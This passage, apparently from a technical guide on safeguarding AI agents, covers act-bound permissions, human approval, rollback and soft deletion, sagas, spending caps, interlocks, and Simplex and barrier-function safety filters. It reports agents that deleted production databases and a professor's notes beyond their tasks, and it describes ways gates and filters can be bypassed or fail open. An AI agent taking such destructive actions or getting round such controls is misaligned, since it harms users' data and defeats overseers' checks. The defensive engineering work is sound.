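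Das published reference code and tested it mainly with a $50 refund under a $500 limit. The code passed all 58 tests, which included changing the destination, tool or arguments after the validator had issued the permission, presenting the wrong private key, advancing the counters and making the policy unavailable. Of 100 concurrent attempts to use one permission, exactly one succeeded. The whole sequence took a median of about 0.4 milliseconds, without any network traffic or real payment.

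Under the draft described at the start, the validator must do much more before it issues a permission. It has to check that the model and its behaviour match approved versions, trace where the information came from, verify factual claims and simulate the consequences. Das's separate code for this draft passed 74 tests, but it has no real system for gathering evidence and no complete simulator, so the hardest checks are still only described.

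### When the effector cannot act alone

If an effector only checks permissions, an attacker may take it over and skip the check, or an administrator may switch the check off during an outage. Das therefore describes a stronger form in which the permission supplies something the effector needs to complete the act and does not otherwise have.

A digital wallet that requires two signatures is a simple example. The effector holds one key and the validator the other. The validator signs only the exact transfer it has approved, so a hijacked effector can neither send money on its own nor change the amount. Encryption can protect data in the same way. A server that holds only an encrypted copy of the customer list can't disclose the list until it receives a permission containing the decryption key. Some machines likewise need an enabling signal before they can move.

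This form suits only some effects. A database server that can delete its own files needs nothing more to do so. A payment provider that keeps the record of who owns what can change that record without the shop's signature. Once the server has a decryption key, it can also keep the data and send it again, unless the system confines the key to protected hardware. Das adds that an attacker could try to have a risky act handled under the weaker form, so the permission has to state which form the act requires. Neither form helps if an attacker controls both the validator and the effector.

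Das does not demonstrate the strong form in hardware. In his refund code, the validator, the holder of the permission and the effector are ordinary Python objects, and the test supplies the attestation result. The code marks a permission as used before it triggers the effect, so a crash between the two steps would leave the outcome unclear. For real systems, he recommends remedies such as idempotency keys or transactions. The code for the longer draft handles this better, with a "pending" state between unused and done.

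He also lists problems he has not solved. The draft gives no rule for what should happen if a permission covers a batch of database changes and the effector fails halfway. It also has no worked-out method for handling agents whose acts are each within bounds but add up to something forbidden.

### Choosing between them

| | EBL-Core | Das architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 49 fixed checks and 200 races, all by its own authors | 58 and 74 tests in two programs, all by Das |
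| Real agents or payments tested | None | None |
| Complexity | Seven inputs, two policies, a contract and a grant | Up to 30 fields to describe an act; many further checks in the longer draft |
| What the effector must do | Recheck all conditions and act in one indivisible step | Verify the permission; in the strong form, give up the ability to act alone |

The test results don't favour either design. They confirm that each program follows its own specification, and no outsider has reported attacking either one. EBL-Core is easier to assess because it defines each condition precisely and states the limits of its claims. Das's design covers more of the problem, including a hijacked effector, but part of it depends on checks that nobody has shown to work.

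Both designs fail if the effector also accepts ordinary credentials. Neither would have stopped the PocketOS deletion unless Railway's API had required the permission.

The shop can build the most useful parts of both designs into its adapter without adopting either in full. Each permission would contain a signed hash of the exact refund and an expiry time, and would work only once. The adapter would also check the order again just before paying. In Fatmi's tests, his system refused every reused permission, which suggests that this much is practical. If the gate and the adapter are one program that decides and pays in the same step, the shop can leave out the signature and keep only the recheck and the idempotency key.

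### Tying a human approval to what the person saw

When an employee approves a refund, the permission has to match the action, and the action has to match what was on the employee's screen. An ordinary click on "Approve" ensures neither. The shop can connect all three in this order:

1. The gate fixes the complete record of the refund.
2. Trusted software generates the text on the screen from that record, for example "Refund $40.00 to the card used for order 1182".
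3. The employee approves with a phone or security key, which signs a hash of both the record and the text.
4. The gate issues a permission only if the signed hash matches the refund it is about to allow.

If the agent later raises the amount to $45 to include postage, the hash changes and the employee has to approve again. For a batch of 30 refunds, the hash should cover every line, so nobody can add another refund after the approval.

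Das would also tie the approval to the predicted consequence, the employee's role, the time and the effector.

The weak point is that the text on the screen may not match the record being signed. If the text comes from the agent's own description, the employee may read "$40" and sign a record of $400, and every later check will pass. An attacker who controls the approval page can cause the same mismatch. To prevent this, the EU payment regulation requires payment companies to protect the displayed information as well as the amount and the payee. For large payments, the shop can use a separate device to decode the record and show its details.

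*Never the Number* (Zhelun Wu, 2026; a different Wu led EBL-Core) offers a pattern for such confirmations. It comes from a system that answered business questions from a database for about two years. A language model helped work out what the user was asking, and the software restated the question in plain language. Once the user confirmed it, ordinary code computed the answer without a model. In Wu's extension to agents, a model may influence which action the system proposes but never which one it executes, and each confirmed request must lead to exactly one effect. He has not built such a system and presents the extension as a hypothesis.

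Whether the pattern works depends on what the confirmation includes. In one of Wu's examples, a financial figure depends on the accounting basis used to compute it. A confirmation that omits the basis is worse than none, because the user feels reassured about something they never checked. "Refund order 1182?" has the same fault, because it omits the amount and whether the money goes to the card or becomes store credit.

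People can approve a complete confirmation without reading it. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would have produced valid signatures. A signed approval proves which refund a particular employee accepted and what text the software displayed, but not that the employee thought about it.

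## Delaying, limiting and undoing effects

Some bad actions will get through any set of checks. For example, if an employee signs an approval for the wrong refund, every check on the permission will pass. A system therefore also needs ways to limit the damage from bad actions and reverse what it can. The right technique depends on the kind of effect.

| Class of effect | Example | Main technique |
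|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent rewrites a product description | Save a snapshot and roll back |
| Reversible for a time | The agent deletes a storage volume | Delay the real deletion |
| Only compensable | The agent refunds the wrong customer | Offset it with a second action, and cap the total |
| Irreversible | The agent emails one customer's address to another, or a machine injures someone | Hold the action until every check is complete |

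### Deciding which class an action belongs to

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway's staff could restore the data. Leaking an address fails the third, so no backup can undo it.

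An action's name often does not reveal its class. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab brought back the contents of a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost text typed into a formatted editor.

Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry that rates 536 tools for agents. Of the 203 tools that change something, it rates 115 as irreversible. The ratings are drafts and open to dispute even within the team. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class. Developers should therefore work out the class of each action in their own system. Until then, it is safest to treat the action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does with any tool it doesn't recognise.

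### Snapshots and rollback

Rollback is now fast enough to use after any action inside a sandbox. DeltaBox, which saves only changes, freezes the current layer of files and sends later changes to a new layer, so going back means switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program and clones it when needed. It restores files and memory together because a program restored on its own might rely on a file that no longer exists. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured a mean rollback time of 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 when the frozen copy was no longer in memory. Two other sandboxes took 425 and 644 milliseconds on the same work.

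Even a fast rollback system has to decide when to roll back. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) reports that a transactional sandbox rolled back 100% of failed commands. That result comes from 20 attempts, so it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The larger problem is that the sandbox restores its snapshot only when a command ends with an error, and discards the snapshot when the command succeeds. If an agent successfully deletes the wrong folder, and the sandbox's list of forbidden commands doesn't block the command, the sandbox can't restore the folder.

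YoloFS avoids this by keeping the old files until the user commits the agent's changes. The agent works as if its changes were real, but they stay in a staging area, and it cannot commit them itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. In the other three, the damage was still staged, so the user could reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. The user's final review matters more than the agent's self-correction, which often failed in the Caper study.

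Rolling back can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on someone else's behalf, and then restored the agent's snapshot. The later edit disappeared in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved it when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. If the online shop notices at noon that its agent corrupted some orders at ten, restoring the whole database would erase two hours of genuine orders. The shop should reverse only the agent's changes, and only where nobody has changed the same record since.

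Restoring the agent itself can also cause it to repeat an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the state of the world. If the shop returns the agent to a point before it sent a refund, the agent has no record of the refund and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this failure and reports that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback. The shop should store its list of refunds and their idempotency keys where a rollback can't change them.

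### Railway's two ways to delete a volume

Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, makes a destructive command reversible for a time. The service marks the data as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a set period. Until then, the service can undo the deletion by removing the mark.

Railway's dashboard worked this way, giving users 48 hours to restore a deleted volume through an emailed link, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had already lost a production database because of this difference, eleven or twelve days before PocketOS lost its data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, explains that the database couldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. On 13 April, the customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them with `volumeDelete`, but deleted the wrong one.

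A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, without mentioning the disaster backups that later saved PocketOS. The thread records no recovery and does not mention an AI agent. The missing delay, which Railway's documentation described openly, was a danger to anyone who used the API.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its deletion delay to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that a runaway script or overeager agent should not be able to wipe out data with one request. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

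As a general rule, protection must be built into the effector and apply to every caller. Railway had built its delay into only one route to the deletion, and both customers used another. A delay in the agent's own software would have had the same weakness, because the next script or employee might not use that software. The command that ends the delay early needs the same protection, because an agent whose token authorizes immediate erasure can skip the undo window.

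Abdelwahab writes that with this change the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is true of the exact request the agent sent, but only for the first 48 hours. The new delay doesn't stop an agent with a database login from emptying every table without deleting the volume. The customer would then need a backup from before the tables were emptied.

### An undo window has to outlast detection

Undo works only if

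time to notice + time to respond < length of the window.

Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday, and staff first notice at 9 am on Monday, 63 hours later. A 48-hour window would have closed at 6 pm on Sunday. A 72-hour window would still leave them nine hours to act.

Users notice most reported accidents quickly. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report showed when the user noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% never. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since people can't report damage they haven't found. The cases that users never noticed typically involved stolen credentials, for which an undo window would have been useless.

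The right length therefore depends on what the data is for. If a live booking database disappears, customers complain within minutes. If an agent deletes last year's tax records, nobody may look for them until spring. A company can lengthen the window for rarely used data, or shorten the time it takes to notice a loss by sending a message about every deletion, as Railway's dashboard did. The message has to reach a person, because if the shop's agent handles the mailbox that receives it, the agent might file away the only warning.

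### Two recoveries from backup

When the undo window has closed or never existed, recovery depends on a separate copy of the data. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 31% of users recovered their data easily, 29% recovered it with substantial effort, and 40% permanently lost some or all of it.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from the agent saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, and had not restored them. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*. Synchronisation alone would have copied the deletion to every device, but Dropbox also keeps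 deleted files for a limited period, and Baude learned of the loss within hours, partly because the agent reported it.

A month earlier, the makers of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show, had lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its release. The backup system had also failed, so they had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed the deletion on an AI agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

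The answer makes little difference to recovery. Baude had a copy he could restore, but the television producers discovered only when they needed one that they had no such copy. Nobody should rely on a backup until they have restored something from it. The agent's credentials should also not allow it to delete the backup.

### Compensating actions and sagas

Undoing a refund that has already reached a customer's card requires a compensating action, such as a new charge. Compensation gets harder when a task with several steps fails partway through.

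Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a method for such tasks. A saga is a series of transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which every transaction but the last has a compensating transaction C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ₋₁. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run. Either every step completes,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the system stops after some step j and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

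T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose the shop's agent exchanges a broken lamp for a cheaper one. It reserves the new lamp, books a courier, and refunds the $15 difference. If the payment provider rejects the refund, the system cancels the courier and then releases the lamp. The refund comes last, so the shop never has to take it back if the exchange fails. In general, the step that is hardest to offset should go last.

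Compensation doesn't return everything to its earlier state. In an example from Garcia-Molina and Salem, a saga reserves a seat on a flight and later cancels it. The cancellation has to subtract one from the current number of reservations, because restoring the old number would erase bookings that other passengers had made since. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes the purpose of compensation as undoing one transaction's effects while leaving intact the later transactions that relied on it. Some traces remain. A customer who saw a lamp listed as sold out before compensation restored the stock may have bought one elsewhere, and a courier may charge a cancellation fee.

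The compensating code also has to be available after a crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that a saga's first transaction store all the code that later steps might need. For an agent, this means writing and testing the cancellation procedures before it starts, instead of asking the model to improvise them afterwards. Some agent systems rely on models for compensation, which carries the same risk as letting a model check its own work. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails, while STRATUS has an "undo agent" that works back through a list of completed actions.

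A saga guards against unfinished work, so a wrong refund that completes normally does not trigger compensation. Somebody has to notice the mistake and start the compensation.

### Holding effects until it is safe to release them

Even compensation is barely possible for a disclosure, so the only useful time to stop one is before it happens. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers call a version of this the output commit problem. After a crash, a computer can return to an earlier state, but it can't take back a message it has already sent. It must therefore hold each message until no crash could force it back to a state before that message. Gray's design follows the same logic by performing real actions only after the transaction commits.

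*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back the effects of an agent's whole task until the task is finished. It makes file changes in a separate copy, puts every outgoing action in an "effect outbox", and tracks which results each later step used. At the end, it checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outgoing actions or discards them all.

Cordon's main example is an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and writes a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Cordon records that the message derives from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the summary no longer contains the exact key.

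An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows. Existing defences, as adapted by Chen and colleagues, prevented 14 of these effects and detected another five too late, while Cordon prevented all 45. But Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that span several steps, and they tested their own adaptations of the other defences, so the comparison favours Cordon. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Once Cordon has released an effect, it can only record the effect or help to compensate for it. After a crash, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

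An agent can't receive a reply to a message that is still being held. If the shop's agent needs to ask a customer for an order number, it can't wait until the end of the task to send the question. The shop could let such questions go out at once from a fixed template and hold only messages that the agent has written freely. Held messages must also be checked during the delay, because a harmful email that nobody examines does the same harm when it goes out ten minutes later.

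Some disclosures begin when an agent reads a secret, before anything leaves the system. Zhong and colleagues point out that the agent cannot undo that reading. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, although it lets the agent change other files freely and deals with those changes later.

### Spending and rate caps

Refunds are too frequent for a person to examine each one, and compensation often fails. A cap limits how much can go wrong before someone notices. Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent issue 120 refunds an hour at $40 each, all of them wrong, and the staff notice after six hours:

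120 × $40 × 6 = $28,800.

With a cap of $2,000 a day, the gate blocks every refund after the 50th, which comes about 25 minutes in. The loss for that day is at most $2,000, however long the fault goes unnoticed. If reaching the cap also sends an alert, the staff learn of the problem after about 25 minutes instead of six hours.

This bound depends on how the shop defines a day. If the count resets at midnight and the fault starts at ten in the evening, the agent can pay out $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 after it. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this. A daily cap also doesn't limit the total loss. A fault that nobody notices for 30 days could cost $60,000, and a fraudster could stay just below the limit throughout.

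Like the limit on each order, the cap must count every refund, whoever requests it.

A cap that is too low blocks legitimate refunds. If the shop normally refunds $1,200 a day, a daily cap of $2,000 leaves some room, but a faulty batch of lamps could produce $5,000 of valid claims in one morning. The gate should then pass any claims over the cap to staff. An attacker might also use up the cap to delay other customers' refunds, so a smaller limit for each customer is useful.

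Caps can apply to things other than money. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a cleanup command stayed inside the agent's permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them. For email, the shop could limit the number of recipients and the number of customer records in each message, since a single email can disclose the whole customer list.

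Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget for compensable actions as an alternative to asking a person each time. Such a budget might be needed because their policy, which sorts actions by reversibility, did not interrupt less often than a simple rule that asks before every change. In a replay of 1,209 recorded harmless tasks, the policy would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The replay did not include a budget, so nobody has yet measured how many interruptions one would prevent.

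## Stopping machines: interlocks and safety filters for physical action

No later action can undo an injury, so a system that moves machines has to prevent harmful motion before it starts. Agents may soon be able to operate many more machines. According to Zhu and Cai, in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer through which agents could find and control many kinds of programmable device. Engineers protected people from machines long before agents existed, and many of their methods work regardless of how the controller makes its decisions.

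### Why machines are both easier and harder to protect

Suppose the online shop's warehouse has a motorised cart that an agent directs. The cart travels at up to 2 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and its brakes respond 0.1 seconds after a command. To stop from full speed, it needs

2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres.

A safeguard must therefore start braking before the cart is within 0.7 metres of an obstacle. The shop can calculate this distance in advance and nothing the agent outputs can change it, whereas no such calculation shows whether a customer's lamp really arrived broken. The cart also has a defined safe state, standing still. At half the speed it needs only 0.225 metres to stop, so a speed limit is a simple and effective protection.

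In other respects the guarantee is weaker than one for software. It relies on sensors, which only estimate distances, whereas a database stores an order number exactly. If a sensor could overestimate the distance by 10 centimetres, the safeguard has to start braking 10 centimetres earlier. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the cart needs 1.2 metres to stop. Brakes also wear out, and a crushed hand can't be undone, whereas lost data can often be restored from a backup.

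Stopping a machine can be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, an arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, and a cart may stop in front of a fire exit. The designer has to choose the safe state for each machine, which may be "hold position" or "land" rather than "off".

### Interlocks and safety levels

An interlock is a safety function that prevents dangerous motion, usually by cutting power, whatever the controller commands. Suppose the shop's packing machine stands behind a fence with a door. In a hard-wired interlock, opening the door also opens a switch in the circuit that powers the motor. The agent can still command the motor to run, but the motor receives no current. If the interlock depends on several sensors, a separate safety controller with its own program can cut the power instead. The agent must have no way to change that program.

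A hard-wired interlock meets the conditions for a reference monitor unusually well, because all the motor's power passes through one switch that software can't alter and an electrician can inspect. It can also fail closed, if it is wired so that a broken wire cuts the power just as an open door does. But a heavy blade keeps turning after the power goes off, so the door must either stay locked until the blade stops or be far enough away that nobody can reach the blade before then. Zhu and Cai suggest that laboratory software limited to approved procedures behind interlocks may deserve more trust than an agent with unrestricted network access and credentials, even if the agent's work seems less consequential.

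IEC 61508 grades the reliability of such functions in four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a function needed at most once a year, SIL 3 requires a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs describes this as at most one dangerous failure per 1,000 demands. A company with 1,000 such machines, each needing its interlock once a year, could still have about one failure a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits the probability of failure per hour.

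The limit applies to the whole safety function, and Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers must assess every component. If a door sensor fails on 0.04% of demands, the safety controller on 0.01% and the power switch on 0.06%, the interlock fails on about 0.11%, which is slightly too often for SIL 3 even though each part alone is within the limit.

By comparison, a 17% miss rate like that of Claude Code's auto mode would not meet even SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten demands. But the two figures measure different things, because the classifier fails by misjudging difficult cases, while an interlock only has to detect a simple condition and act on it. The SIL figure also does not account for designers choosing the wrong condition. If they forget a second door in the fence, even a very reliable switch on the first will not protect someone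 who enters through the second.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

An interlock usually stops the work. The Simplex architecture instead lets an unverified controller run the machine as long as a simpler one could still keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its three main parts: a high-performance primary controller that is not fully verified, a backup controller that produces safe commands, and a monitor that switches control between them. In the warehouse, the agent would drive the cart, the backup would only brake, and the monitor would compare the cart's speed with its distance from the nearest obstacle.

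The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that predicts whether the machine would stay safe if the primary controller ran for one more control interval and the safety controller then took over. If it would, the primary controller keeps control for that interval. Suppose the cart's monitor runs this check every 0.05 seconds. The cart can travel 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the brakes when less than 0.8 metres remain.

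With this design, the shop doesn't have to verify the agent, only the monitor and the backup. The guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle. They should have their own processor, because an agent that overloads a shared one could delay the check until it is too late.

A second copy of the agent would help much less. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, so Simplex pairs the primary controller with a different, simpler algorithm. The paper extends this idea to perception, because even a perfect braking program can't respond to an obstacle the system never detects.

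Some good backup controllers, including those that use neural networks, are hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks while the system runs. In its case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a related approach, in which the system can always return to the last trajectory it computed to be safe.

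Simplex is still proposed for machines controlled by learned models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as the layer that enforces safety during operation, because complete verification of realistic systems of this kind is still not possible.

### Safety filters: the nearest permitted command

A Simplex monitor intervenes by replacing the primary controller's command completely, whereas a safety filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Adjusting a command this way suits physical motion better than most software actions. A cart that slows down can still reach its destination, but reducing a $400 refund to $50 would rarely give the right refund.

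The designer first describes the machine's situation by a state x, such as its position and speed, and chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The safe set is then all x with

h(x) ≥ 0.

For a collision, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus a margin. The filter permits a command only if it satisfies the control barrier condition,

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition does not let h fall any further. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as the machine approaches the edge. A machine that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition stays there. A function h for which a suitable command always exists is called a control barrier function.

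Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the agent's:

u_safe = the command u with the smallest ‖u − u_agent‖² that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If the agent's own command is permitted, it passes unchanged.

For the cart, let h be the distance to a fixed obstacle minus 0.2 metres, a margin for the delay in the brakes. As the cart approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes v ≤ 2h. Suppose the agent keeps requesting 1.5 m/s.

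| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cart were travelling at its full speed of 2 m/s, the filter would start to slow it at 1.2 metres, well before the last possible point at 0.7 metres.

The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the machine can carry out the filter's commands, so α has to fit the machine. With α(h) = 10h, the filter would allow 2 m/s until only 0.4 metres remained. The cart's brakes couldn't then follow the filter's commands, and the cart would hit the obstacle.

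### Tests on robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs the motions of a robot arm. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter called AEGIS to the output of one such model, π0.5. A second model uses the instruction and an image to identify the object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates that object, measures its shape with depth cameras, and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h measures the separation between the two.

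Three later studies extended or tested this approach with the same model. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protected the whole arm and any object it held. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) added protection for the wrist and forearm and tracked moving obstacles. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter like AEGIS on a real arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run.

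The table compares the same model without and with a filter. The studies count collisions differently, so the rows do not rank the filters.

| Study | Test | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation, fixed obstacles | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, fixed obstacles | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, mostly moving obstacles | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
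| Huang and colleagues | Real arm, two tasks | 0 of 40 → 40 of 40 | 15 of 40 → 2 of 40 |

The filters prevent many collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own rules, where it avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes. Their own newer filter reached only 76.7% when it didn't protect the held object, so most of its advantage over AEGIS came from that protection. But the two filters completed tasks without a collision about equally often (54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for the newer filter), because the newer filter completed fewer tasks overall.

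The filters are also fast enough to correct a slow model. On Agarwal's hardware, one call to the model took 177 milliseconds, long enough for the shop's cart to travel 35 centimetres at full speed. The filter's calculation took about 2 milliseconds.

### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. The second model can identify the wrong object. The software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre to remove stray readings, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The rest of the arm has no protection. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to causes like these, not to the barrier condition.

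Better perception would not prevent every collision. When Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion in one of the moving-obstacle tests, collisions fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%. The filter still approximated how the arm's links move and did not protect the elbow and upper arm. Wilkinson and colleagues add that no filter can avoid an obstacle the cameras never detect, and that a held object may slip out of the shape the filter protects. An obstacle can also approach faster than the arm can move away.

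In that last case, there may be no permitted command. When there is none, Agarwal's program carries out the model's original command and records the event, so it fails open. Stopping may not help either if the arm is in the path of something moving. A better design would hand control to a tested backup, as Simplex does. Agarwal lists safe fallbacks as future work.

Wilkinson and colleagues showed their filter working on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but they report no failure rate. Agarwal's real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without. Huang and colleagues had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles, across both models and all the training methods they tried. Their result may be better because their obstacle stood still, while in Agarwal's runs a person carried the obstacle across the arm's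 path.

### When the filter leads the model astray

Huang and colleagues' filter made the arm safe, but with π0.5 the arm rarely finished its task. When the filter pushes the arm around an obstacle, the arm reaches positions that were rare in the model's training, and the model can no longer finish the task. The second model they tested, GR00T N1.5, did better, completing 40% of runs on each task with the filter.

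They then changed the training demonstrations without increasing their number. People guided the arm along varied routes, or around obstacles from above and from either side. With these demonstrations and the filter on, π0.5 completed 65% to 90% of runs without a collision, depending on the task and the kind of demonstration.

This training could not replace the filter. With the filter switched off, the retrained π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after learning varied routes and in 65% after learning to avoid obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, those figures fell to 50% and 35%. A developer who adds a filter should therefore also retrain the model to work with it, and measure both collisions and completed tasks.

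### The right object for the right person

Suppose an arm at the shop's collection desk hands the parcel for order 1128 to a courier who came for order 1182. The arm moves slowly and touches nothing on the way, so h stays positive throughout. The filter has worked as designed, but it can't prevent this mistake because its collision limits cover only distances and speeds, not who owns the parcel.

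Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off between guardrails that cover many kinds of behaviour but enforce limits weakly, and guardrails that enforce a few limits strongly. A collision filter is the second kind. It can enforce "don't touch the stove" because software can measure the distance to the stove, but it can't enforce "be empathetic", which has no such measurement.

Even a collision filter needs some information about the task, because a robot has to touch the object it picks up. Wilkinson and colleagues' software finds the target named in the instruction and removes it from the map of obstacles. If the software mistook another object for the target, the filter would stop protecting that object. In Agarwal's tests, the naming model chose the wrong object to guard in 6 of 624 episodes, and these errors were not visible in the overall collision rate.

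Researchers are trying to make safety filters enforce semantic constraints, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work that used barrier filters for this. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether one learned filter can follow several safety rules stated in ordinary language, including rules absent from its training. It also evaluates eleven vision-language models as judges of whether a robot has violated a constraint. Such a judge can make mistakes, as an action classifier can, so relying on one reintroduces an error rate.

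For the collection desk, a simpler option is to treat opening the gripper as a separate action that needs its own permission. The gate would let the gripper open only if the scanned parcel label and the courier's collection code belong to the same order. The collision filter would then control only how the arm moves.

### The enabling signal

Nuclear weapons are an older example of a machine that must never act by accident. Their designers isolate the detonators from any source of energy until a specific signal arrives. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes one missile's firing system, in which two barriers inside the weapon block the energy, and each opens only after it receives its own unique signal. A separate sensor keeps circuits disconnected unless the missile accelerates as it should after launch.

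The signal that opens a barrier has to be a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A fire or short circuit can easily put a steady voltage on a wire, so a barrier that opened to any voltage would offer little protection. Designers also try to ensure that some part needed for detonation fails before an accident becomes severe enough to destroy the barriers.

Safeguards that can all fail in the same accident are not independent, so several of them may protect less than their number suggests. In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. According to a later memo by Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch prevented it from detonating.

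The shop could apply the same principle to a cutting machine by keeping its motor disconnected from power until the gate sends an enabling signal. A software crash or a lost connection then cannot start the motor. A fixed signal pattern would protect against accidents, but an agent that found the pattern in a file could send it again. The signal should therefore also be an act-bound permission.

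## Testing whether the protection holds

A team can design a gate, a permission or an enabling signal correctly and still connect it wrongly. To find such mistakes, the team has to test the finished system. It should attack the protection directly instead of waiting for the model to misbehave, because a route around the protection can go unnoticed for years if the model behaves well.

### Seven tests for the refund agent

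Most of the tests can run on a copy of the online shop's system, connected to a test account at the payment provider. The first test must also run on the live system, because a forgotten token may exist only there. For the live test, the shop can use an order it placed with its own card, so any refund that isn't blocked goes back to the shop.

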